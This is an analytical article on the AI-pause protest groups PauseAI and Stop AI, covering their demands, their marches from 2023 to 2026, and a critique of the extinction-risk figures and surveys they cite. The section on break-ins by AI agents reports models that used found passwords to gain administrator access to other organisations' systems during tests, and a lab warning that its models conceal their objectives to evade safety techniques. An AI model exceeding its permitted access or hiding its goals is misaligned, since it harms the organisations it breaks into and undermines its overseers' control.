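# PauseAI and Stop AI: protests that quote the AI labs' own risk estimates

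## The two groups, their demands and their protests

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that protest against the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Stop AI formed in California in 2024 and is based in Oakland. Members of both groups think AI may cause human extinction, and they argue this largely by quoting the heads of AI companies and citing surveys in which AI researchers estimate the odds. PauseAI wants companies to stop training more powerful systems until someone can show that such systems are safe, while Stop AI wants a permanent ban and the destruction of existing general-purpose systems.

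Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to a catastrophic outcome, often human extinction. Speakers differ on the outcome and the period they have in mind, so two people who give the same number may mean different things. A lab here is a company developing the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

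### From an open letter to a protest group

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

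Meindertsma was then running a software firm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had first made him worry about AI, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the worry acute. He was 31 when Meaker profiled him for Wired in *Safety First* (2023), and he told her that he cried every other day. He put his job on hold and started a protest group. Its name came from the letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

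PauseAI's main demand also came from the open letter, but the signatories had asked for a six-month halt and PauseAI set no end date. PauseAI's *About Us* says the halt should last "until we can prove it's safe and keep it under democratic control". The group wants governments to set up an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train general AI systems only if they could guarantee safety, and could release a model only once it had no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI's British chapter adds that the agency would decide when anyone may build a more powerful system, and that a large enough group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman one. This veto would give bargaining power to states that fear being left out. The chapter thinks such a deal could be enforced because few companies make the advanced chips that AI training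 needs.

### The first protests, 2023 and 2024

PauseAI held its first protest on 23 May 2023, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. In its announcement, the group said it chose Microsoft because the company had put $13 billion into OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic (PauseAI, 2023). But it directed its demands at governments, asking the European Union in particular to call a summit on AI risk and pause development. Politico reported the next day that five people attended.

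The British chapter began even smaller. Joseph Miller, now its director, told the Westminster Extra that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Miller was recalling the protest three years later, and PauseAI's own list of milestones leaves it out. There seems to be no documented protest outside Anthropic in 2023 or 2024. PauseAI's list includes none, but since it omits the DeepMind protest, it could also have omitted one at Anthropic.

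On 21 October 2023, less than two weeks before the first international AI Safety Summit, the group held protests in several countries, including one in San Francisco. The announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, was published the day before, so its claim about size was a prediction. In it, the group made separate demands of policymakers, summit guests and companies. It wanted policymakers to forbid companies to build superintelligence, with rules and hardware restrictions that apply before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. It asked summit guests to put safety ahead of economic growth. It asked companies, which the organisers described as frightened but stuck in a race, to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. This last request became the main demand of a much bigger march more than two years later.

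The summit took place at Bletchley Park, north of London, at the start of November, and PauseAI protested outside. The governments there signed a declaration that acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI. Meindertsma called it a small first step and asked for binding treaties, citing the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. In February 2024 PauseAI members gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Besides warning of extinction, they objected that OpenAI had just changed a usage policy that had kept its models out of military work.

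The most widespread protest of this period took place on 13 May 2024, a week before the second summit, in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported for Time on demonstrations in thirteen countries, including the United States, Brazil, Germany and Australia. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted fourteen cities. In London, Gordon found only about 20 people outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of AI. They wanted governments to freeze work on new cutting-edge models unless companies allowed a thorough safety evaluation first. Their motives were mixed. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had seen demand for her work fall since ChatGPT came out, but she said her main reason was the warnings from prize-winning researchers and from "the CEOs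 of the AI companies themselves". In San Francisco, on the day OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-4o, protesters had a sign advising the company's staff to quit.

### Stop AI and the permanent ban

The protesters already disagreed about tactics by then, and Wired put the split in the headline of its report on the 2024 protests. Stop AI formed that year. TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* names Guido Reichstadter as its founder; Sam Kirchner was a co-founder. People worried about AI had mostly advised labs and governments, and were wary of street campaigning because they feared it would stop them being taken seriously. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) contrasts Stop AI with that approach and compares the group to Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups that break the law openly to force an issue. PauseAI's protests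 have a sign-up page and a code of conduct, while Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post from October 2024, explains the reasoning behind the blockades. It cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence, but adds that most of them probably do not feel strongly yet, since answering a poll requires no commitment. The blockades are meant to show those who are worried that they can act. Stop AI's written proposal sets out a longer-term plan based on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that peaceful campaigns that engage 3.5% of a country's population very often succeed in bringing down a government. In the United States, that is about twelve million people. Stop AI would try to reach that number there first, because the leading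 companies are there, and then help people in China and Russia to resist their own governments. Stopping an industry is different from bringing down a government, and Stop AI says it uses the statistic only to show the power of peaceful protest.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on building AGI because, it argues, no experiment could ever show that an AGI will stay safe forever. PauseAI would lift its pause once someone proves safety. Stop AI's members think this proof is impossible, and they want a new US federal agency for AI whose staff must all believe that AGI cannot be controlled. If they are right, PauseAI's pause would never end either, and the two demands would have the same effect on future systems.

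PauseAI and Stop AI make different demands about existing AI systems. PauseAI wants to restrict training and would leave existing models in use. Its threshold has risen over time. In May 2024 it was anything more powerful than GPT-4; by September 2026, with GPT-4 long surpassed, Miller was asking companies not to develop "the next generation of AI". Stop AI kept its threshold at GPT-4. It wants governments to make companies shut down and destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, to disband any company devoted solely to building such models, and to close the relevant division of any other company. Governments would track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. Beyond AGI, the proposal would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, destroy what exists, and let the members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their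 work.

To make the ban enforceable, Stop AI proposes a limit on the total number of floating point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) used to train a model. The first cap is 10^25 operations, which Stop AI says is roughly what GPT-4 took. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so any fixed cap permits more capable models over time. Stop AI therefore wants to lower the cap in advance, to 10^12, for everything that uses a neural network (software that learns by adjusting a large set of internal numbers).

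That is a reduction by a factor of ten trillion. A good gaming graphics card performs tens of trillions of operations per second and would reach the lower cap in under a tenth of a second. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each internal number and each word of training text. A model with a million internal numbers, which is tiny by present standards, would reach the cap after some 170,000 words, the length of one long novel. AlexNet, the image classifier whose win in a 2012 competition set off the current boom, needed around 5 × 10^17 operations, several hundred thousand times the limit. The lower cap would forbid chatbots and nearly every other neural network in daily use, including those for speech recognition, machine translation, face recognition on phones and reading medical scans. It would still allow networks of about the size that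 students train as a first exercise, and programs that involve no neural network.

I doubt that Stop AI intended quite this.

 

Stop AI writes that the cap would leave room for some specialised tools, and compares the cap to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with "80 teraFLOPs". But that figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while the cap limits the total number of operations, so Watson at full speed would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. The group wants a gradual phase-out to prevent infrastructure from collapsing, but adds that collapse would still be better than extinction.

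### From the labs' doors to Downing Street

PauseAI coordinated another round of international protests for the French AI summit in February 2025, with protesters in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joining. In June 2025 it returned to Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI calls this its biggest protest up to then. It drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In August, more than 60 British politicians made the same complaint in an open letter.

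On 28 February 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's London office through the King's Cross district, past the offices of Meta, DeepMind and Google. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on the harm AI does now and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop it. The demand to the labs was a more exact version of the one from October 2023. In the invitation, PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to declare support for a pause on two conditions: that every other player paused at the same time, and that independent auditors monitored each company and country. Because of these conditions, a chief executive could agree without having to stop any work immediately.

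Accounts of the crowd's size differ widely. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) put it at more than 300. Transformer reported an estimated 300 at the peak, and 500 over the whole day by Pull the Plug's count, which included the discussion meeting afterwards. The columnist Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, saw 100 at the opening rally of what appears to be the same march. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Organisers have little reason to undercount their own march, so about 300 marchers is the most reliable figure. It is less clear how many of them came for a pause. PauseAI's British organisers thought their group and Pull the Plug had turned out in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 each, while one marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to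 one.

Three weeks later, on 21 March, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stop the AI Race, a separate group from PauseAI and Stop AI, organised the march. Futurism reported that the marchers wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to a pause, and that PauseAI members and Reichstadter of Stop AI took part. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an essay by a participant, says that virtually everyone there knew someone else who was going, and that flyers and posters brought in few strangers.

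The London protesters then turned to the government, gathering outside Downing Street, the prime minister's office. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates the protest to 16 September 2026, while Foot dates it to the Tuesday, a day earlier. An Anthropic researcher had just estimated the chance of AI killing everyone, and AI agents that had hacked into companies were in the news. Miller told Foot that huge numbers of people were joining for the first time, and Foot reported tens of thousands of sign-ups within days.

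On 21 November, PauseAI UK led about 1,000 people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Most were young, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, and they asked for an international treaty to temporarily halt the training of the most advanced models. The February marchers had gone from one company's office to the next, but this march passed none of those offices and ended at Downing Street to put the demand to the British government. In that respect it resembled the May 2024 protest, when 20 people stood outside a ministry.

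The British protests grew from two people in 2023 to 1,000 in late 2026. Miller describes this growth as an exponential curve, but two of the protests are hard to treat as evidence of steady growth, because the February crowd came from two groups and the November one followed an autumn of alarming news.

The groups that partnered in February did not do so for the next big march. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through central London on 5 December, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright and data centres as grievances, and calls for regulation and democratic oversight. It does not mention extinction or a pause.

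## What the quoted risk figures say

Both groups tell the public that the people who build AI think it may kill everyone. Most of the statements and numbers they rely on are real, but they often refer to a different outcome or period than a passer-by would assume from a placard.

### Lab leaders and their staff

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. This is the safest thing for the protesters to quote, because it explicitly mentions extinction and nobody disputes who signed it. However,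 it gives no probability or timeframe, so someone who thinks the chance is 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thinks it is 50%.

In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That could include extinction, but also disasters that most people would survive, and Axios gives no time frame. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome than the one he described to Axios. Combining the 25% with Nolan's definition produces a forecast of extinction that Amodei did not make in those words.

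Neither Altman nor Hassabis seems to have published a number. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* had an entry for Amodei in May 2026 but none for the other two, and a group that collects such figures would be unlikely to leave out one from the head of OpenAI. Meindertsma's own entry on the list is 40%, which already reflects an assumption that his movement has a fair chance of success, since he explains the 60% chance of avoiding doom largely with the words "we can pause".

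Altman has instead supplied two phrases that Stop AI quotes. In a press release for a protest at OpenAI's office, Stop AI (2025) quoted his statement in a January 2023 interview that in the worst case AI will mean "lights out for all of us". The quotation is fair because Stop AI kept the words "in the worst case", but a worst case can be very unlikely, and Altman did not say how likely he thought this one was.

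The other phrase is Altman's remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime. Stop AI cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers for it, which is the wrong document. Altman made the remark in June 2015, on stage at a conference held by Airbnb, and Weinberger (2015) reported it the same day in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not exist yet. Stop AI gives no date, so a reader will assume that he was speaking as head of OpenAI.

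It is hard to say how seriously Altman meant the remark, so it is weak evidence of how worried he was. Read literally, "probably" puts the risk above one half, far higher than Amodei's figure. But a fuller version in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* has "probably, most likely, sort of", which sounds more like a quip than an estimate. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* makes a similar case, and criticizes people for usually leaving off the half about great companies (Stop AI did include it). Altman was evidently worried, though, since he told the same audience that in President Obama's place he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research.

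Stop AI could also choose from several estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, and quoted him as "kind of fifty fifty" on whether humanity survives. Axios gives his estimate of the chance of extinction as 10% to 20%, and PauseAI mentions both an earlier 10% and the later "fifty fifty" remark.

An estimate of the risk of extinction within a stated period came from inside Anthropic in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the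 pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the danger keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count that his post passed 150 million views. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

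Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior people at AI developers are generally more worried. A Pentagon official dismissed all of this as a doom loop.

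Hubinger's estimate is much more specific than Amodei's because it is about everyone dying within ten years. It is still one employee's personal judgement. He wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" about the number. His ten-year period runs to 2036, while Coxon's ended in 2030, so his agreement with Coxon does not mean he sees a 10% chance of everyone dying by 2030.

Later coverage lost some of this precision. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the "more than", but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, rounded the figure to 10%. Maxwell also wrote that the researcher thought current risks were low and that the figure applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in the post Stanciuc quotes. A week later, the IBTimes UK headline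 on the Downing Street protest was "10% Chance of Extinction", with no mention of a decade.

On 26 October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares. In it, Nolan reports, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the organisation share this concern. It also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, could cover.

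Every company that goes public has to list its risks and has good legal reasons to list too many, but other companies have not listed this risk. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) wrote for Axios that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. The reported warning gives protesters an official company statement to quote, but it does not include a probability.

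### The survey behind the 19%

The protesters also cite a survey of the wider field. In the same press release, Stop AI wrote that 2,778 published AI researchers had estimated that building AGI has "a 19% chance of causing human extinction". The source is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey run by the research group AI Impacts.

In October 2023 the team emailed researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of questions. A question about extinction had three versions, and each person saw at most one of them.

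Every version began "What probability do you put on" and went on to name a cause. Every version had the same outcome, the cause "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The rest of the wording differed:

| Cause named | Period named | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
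| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Stop AI's 19% is the mean answer to the question about inability to control AI, which 661 of the survey's 2,778 respondents answered. Half of those 661 gave 10% or less. The question covered both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over what happens to them. Nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 19% belongs to each.

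Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. Yet the mean for loss of control was higher, 19.4% against 16.2%. Different people answered the two questions, but chance would not easily produce a gap this large, and the team had found one in the same direction in 2022. Perhaps the words "inability to control" made respondents picture a vivid story. Stop AI picked the version with the highest mean, which may be partly due to the wording.

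Nearly everyone answered a different question, which is closer to what Stop AI wrote. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The 2,704 people who answered gave it 9% on average, with a median of 5%. That is less than half of Stop AI's figure. (The format may have pulled the number down, since people tend to put something in every box.)

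PauseAI reports the survey more carefully. In its p(doom) list, it labels the machine learning researchers' entry as a 2023 mean, notes that the result depends on the question, and correctly gives the medians as 5% to 10%. It defines p(doom) there as the chance of very bad outcomes such as extinction, so it does not present disempowerment as death.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

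A mean of 14.4% and a median of 5% can describe the same set of answers. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 54%. The mean is 14.4%, and the median is the middle answer, 5%. Four of the five answers are below the mean, and without the 54% answer the mean would be 4.5%.

The real answers are similarly lopsided, with many low numbers and a minority of very high ones. Averaging them makes sense for someone who trusts every respondent equally and wants a single probability from the whole group, but it is a mistake to describe the mean as what researchers typically think.

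Depending on the version of the extinction question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. I think this share would serve the protesters better than the 19%, because it is nearly as alarming and a few extreme answers cannot change it much.

Protesters who rely on this survey would also have to accept its less convenient results. About 68% of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than at present and 38% chose faster. They agreed more about research, with 70% wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

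### How far to trust the researchers' answers

The response rate was 15%, so people who fear AI may have been overrepresented. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and by paying respondents $50. Afterwards they compared samples of people who had and had not replied. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. However, industry and academic respondents gave the same median estimate for extinction, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The team concluded that people strongly worried about AI could not have made up a large part of the sample. That seems right, although even a small number of them could raise the mean.

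Question wording is a bigger problem. Respondents as a group expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047 but every occupation to become automatable only by 2116, and it is hard to see how both could be true. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, and were much lower after they saw the odds of other rare events.

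Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and so would be unlikely to drop to tiny ones after seeing more examples. Their evidence for this is shaky, because two tables contradict each other. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the other, the median for such people on the same question is 5%. On the extinction questions, those who had thought more did give higher estimates, but the difference was modest, with a median of 9% against 5%. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that worry may be what makes people think about the subject.

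"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" acknowledges that its respondents have no special skill at forecasting, but argues that averages of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. PauseAI quotes the experts' estimates as 3% for an existential catastrophe from AI and 12% for a lesser AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was far lower, at 0.38%.

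Most of the apparent gap between Stop AI's 19% and the experts' 3% comes from comparing a mean with a median. The 3% is a median for a narrower outcome, and the comparable median in the AI Impacts survey is 5%. The gap between both groups of experts and the superforecasters is real, and nobody can settle it by checking who was right about past extinctions.

All these answers are also old. The researchers replied seven months after the release of GPT-4, and the superforecasters gave their estimates before ChatGPT came out. AI has since become much more autonomous and much better at hacking, as Axios pointed out during the September uproar. Stop AI was still quoting the 2023 survey in July 2025 as if it were current. People asked the same questions today might give quite different numbers.

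### Break-ins by AI agents

Protesters can now cite events as well as forecasts. A hunger striker outside Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026 wanted the company to label its products with the warning "AI might kill everyone" and to tell users about an OpenAI agent that had compromised accounts on four outside services, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

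Mills reports that Anthropic has also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) explained that the models' instructions described the test as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or had tried to evade oversight.

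These incidents are actual events rather than predictions like a p(doom). They show that AI agents can get into real systems without permission, and that a lab can fail to contain them during its own tests. They can't be used to calculate the chance of extinction. An agent that breaks into a company while carrying out the task its testers set is very different from one that sets out to disempower humanity, and someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept everything Anthropic disclosed.

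## From a risk figure to a demand to stop

Someone could accept every figure the protesters quote and still want AI development to continue. To get from the figures to a halt, PauseAI and Stop AI need further premises. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people building the most advanced AI see a real chance that it will cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.
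3. Stopping would lower the risk.
4. So development should stop, either until someone shows that it is safe (PauseAI) or for ever (Stop AI, because no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe permanently).

### What the builders' warnings are worth

Protesters find the lab leaders' warnings credible because few people invent statements that hurt their own interests. A chief executive who says his product might kill everyone invites regulation, puts off some customers and gives anyone who later sues the company a statement to quote. Courts are wary of second-hand statements, but many make an exception for those that damaged the speaker's interests, for the same reason.

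Sceptics think the warnings are advertising, since investors will pay for a machine powerful enough to end the world. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, his company was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown can also benefit the leading company. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected mainly to letting the industry police itself. PauseAI would agree with him on that point.

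Advertising is a poor explanation for warnings from people with nothing to sell. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Hinton left Google in 2023. In September 2026 he called it "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

Protesters who distrust the labs have another problem, because they rely on the labs' numbers. If Anthropic's assurances about safety are worthless, its leaders' estimates of the risk might be too. The protesters can get around this by using the numbers only to judge the labs' conduct. A man who points a gun he believes is loaded at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done something terrible, even if the chamber was empty. Likewise, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% owes the public a very good reason for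 carrying on, even if the estimate is wrong. This is a strong argument against the labs but a weaker one for a worldwide ban, because a government deciding on a ban has to know how likely disaster actually is.

### Russian roulette and the unsafe aircraft

PauseAI's press release for the London march of February 2026 quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. He said that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies build a superintelligence, which he likened to "playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet". With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of firing it is about 17%, which is within his range. The range looks too high, since the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

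Another common comparison is with an aircraft whose own engineers think it has a one in ten chance of crashing. No sensible passenger would board it, and regulators would not let it take off.

Both comparisons are right about consent. A nervous passenger can decide not to board, but even a person who has never used a chatbot cannot opt out of a technology that might kill everyone. Aviation regulators also require the manufacturer to show that a plane is safe, and Stop AI wants AI developers to bear the same burden of proof.

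The comparisons are much less accurate about the numbers. The odds in Russian roulette come from counting a revolver's chambers, and the odds of a plane crash come from records of tens of millions of flights a year, but a lab employee's 10% is a personal judgement. The timescales also differ. Pulling a trigger takes a second, whereas a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, and many people's p(doom) has no deadline. A 1% annual risk would still be intolerable in any other industry, but it is not what most people picture when they hear "Russian roulette".

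In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei criticizes people who imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrict their models. Mowshowitz soon complained, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. Still, Amodei is right that AI differs from Russian roulette, where careful handling of the revolver doesn't change the odds. His point also supports the protesters' case, since if care lowers the risk, more time to be careful should lower it further.

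Unlike Russian roulette, AI may also bring large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of the two essays, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Like the risk from AI, a pause would be imposed on people who have not agreed to it, including patients who would die during the delay.

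A rough calculation shows the scale of the trade-off. About 60 million people die each year, and a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A pause that cut the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth up to 16 months of delay, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death on Earth. Realistically, AI would prevent fewer deaths, so a longer delay would be worthwhile. The calculation ignores future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse. It suggests that the forgone benefits of AI are a weak objection to a short pause that works, but a serious objection to a permanent ban.

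### Whether a rough probability can justify policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these probabilities at all. A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as a car insurer does, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction or of anything much like it. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine the two methods for asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan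 and Kapoor calculate that these estimates are at least a hundredfold apart.

A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts, except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Being 95% sure of telling which is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore be excellent at predicting elections and still overstate tiny risks by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing.

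Their other, political objection is that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the restrictions are expensive and burden some people much more than others. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on unique events can still be useful for policy. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a very rough figure is enough, because even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will build something humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. If nobody can defend an estimate of 10%, the same is true of 0.01%, and a government that carries on as normal is implicitly relying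 on a low estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this by arguing that governments rightly ignore alien invasions without being able to calculate the odds. The protesters have a reason to take AI more seriously than aliens, because several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and their AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems during tests. This evidence would answer Narayanan and Kapoor better than a mean of 19% does, but it doesn't show that a government should stop AI. "High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research" itself leaves open what form caution should take, and outside testing would count as a precaution.

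Even a reliable probability would not end the argument, because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In an online debate about the protests, one critic said off the cuff that he would accept a pause only if the chance of doom were above one in three. A PauseAI supporter would tolerate about one in 10,000 for each new generation of model, and another participant called even that risk wild because it means 800,000 expected deaths. The critic's threshold is more than 3,000 times the supporter's, a wider gap than the one between the tournament's forecasters. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a podcast interview, Meindertsma said the time to pause had come because the chance that the next training run would create a dangerous AI was already above 1%. That figure is for creating a dangerous system, so the chance of extinction would be lower. If everyone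 learned that the risk was exactly 5%, the critic would still oppose a pause and the protesters would still demand one.

### What the public has agreed to

Stop AI says it "exercises the will of the people". Besides the 63% who wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence, its documents quote the AI Policy Institute's 2023 polls of Americans, in which 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, 72% wanted AI to slow down, and 67% would restrict how powerful models can become even at the risk of falling behind China. PauseAI (2024) puts American support for a pause at between 64% and 69%.

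Newer polls from organisations that do not campaign on AI had similar results. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults think so, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

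These results are good evidence that most Americans have not agreed to the present pace, but weaker evidence of support for either group's demand. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop, as Amodei now does. "Somewhat concerned" includes people who would give up nothing to reduce the risk. The 63% comes closest to Stop AI's position, but it is three years old and does not measure support for destroying existing models. All of these polls cover only one country, while the risk would fall on everyone.

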